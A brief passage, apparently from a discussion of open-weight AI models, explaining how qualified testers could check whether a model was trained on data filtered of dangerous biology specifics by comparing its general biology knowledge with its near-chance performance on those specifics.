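Because the weights are available, qualified testers could look for signs of such filtering themselves by comparing a compliant version's general knowledge of biology with its knowledge of the dangerous specifics. If it did well on the first and close to chance on the second, the model was probably trained on filtered data.
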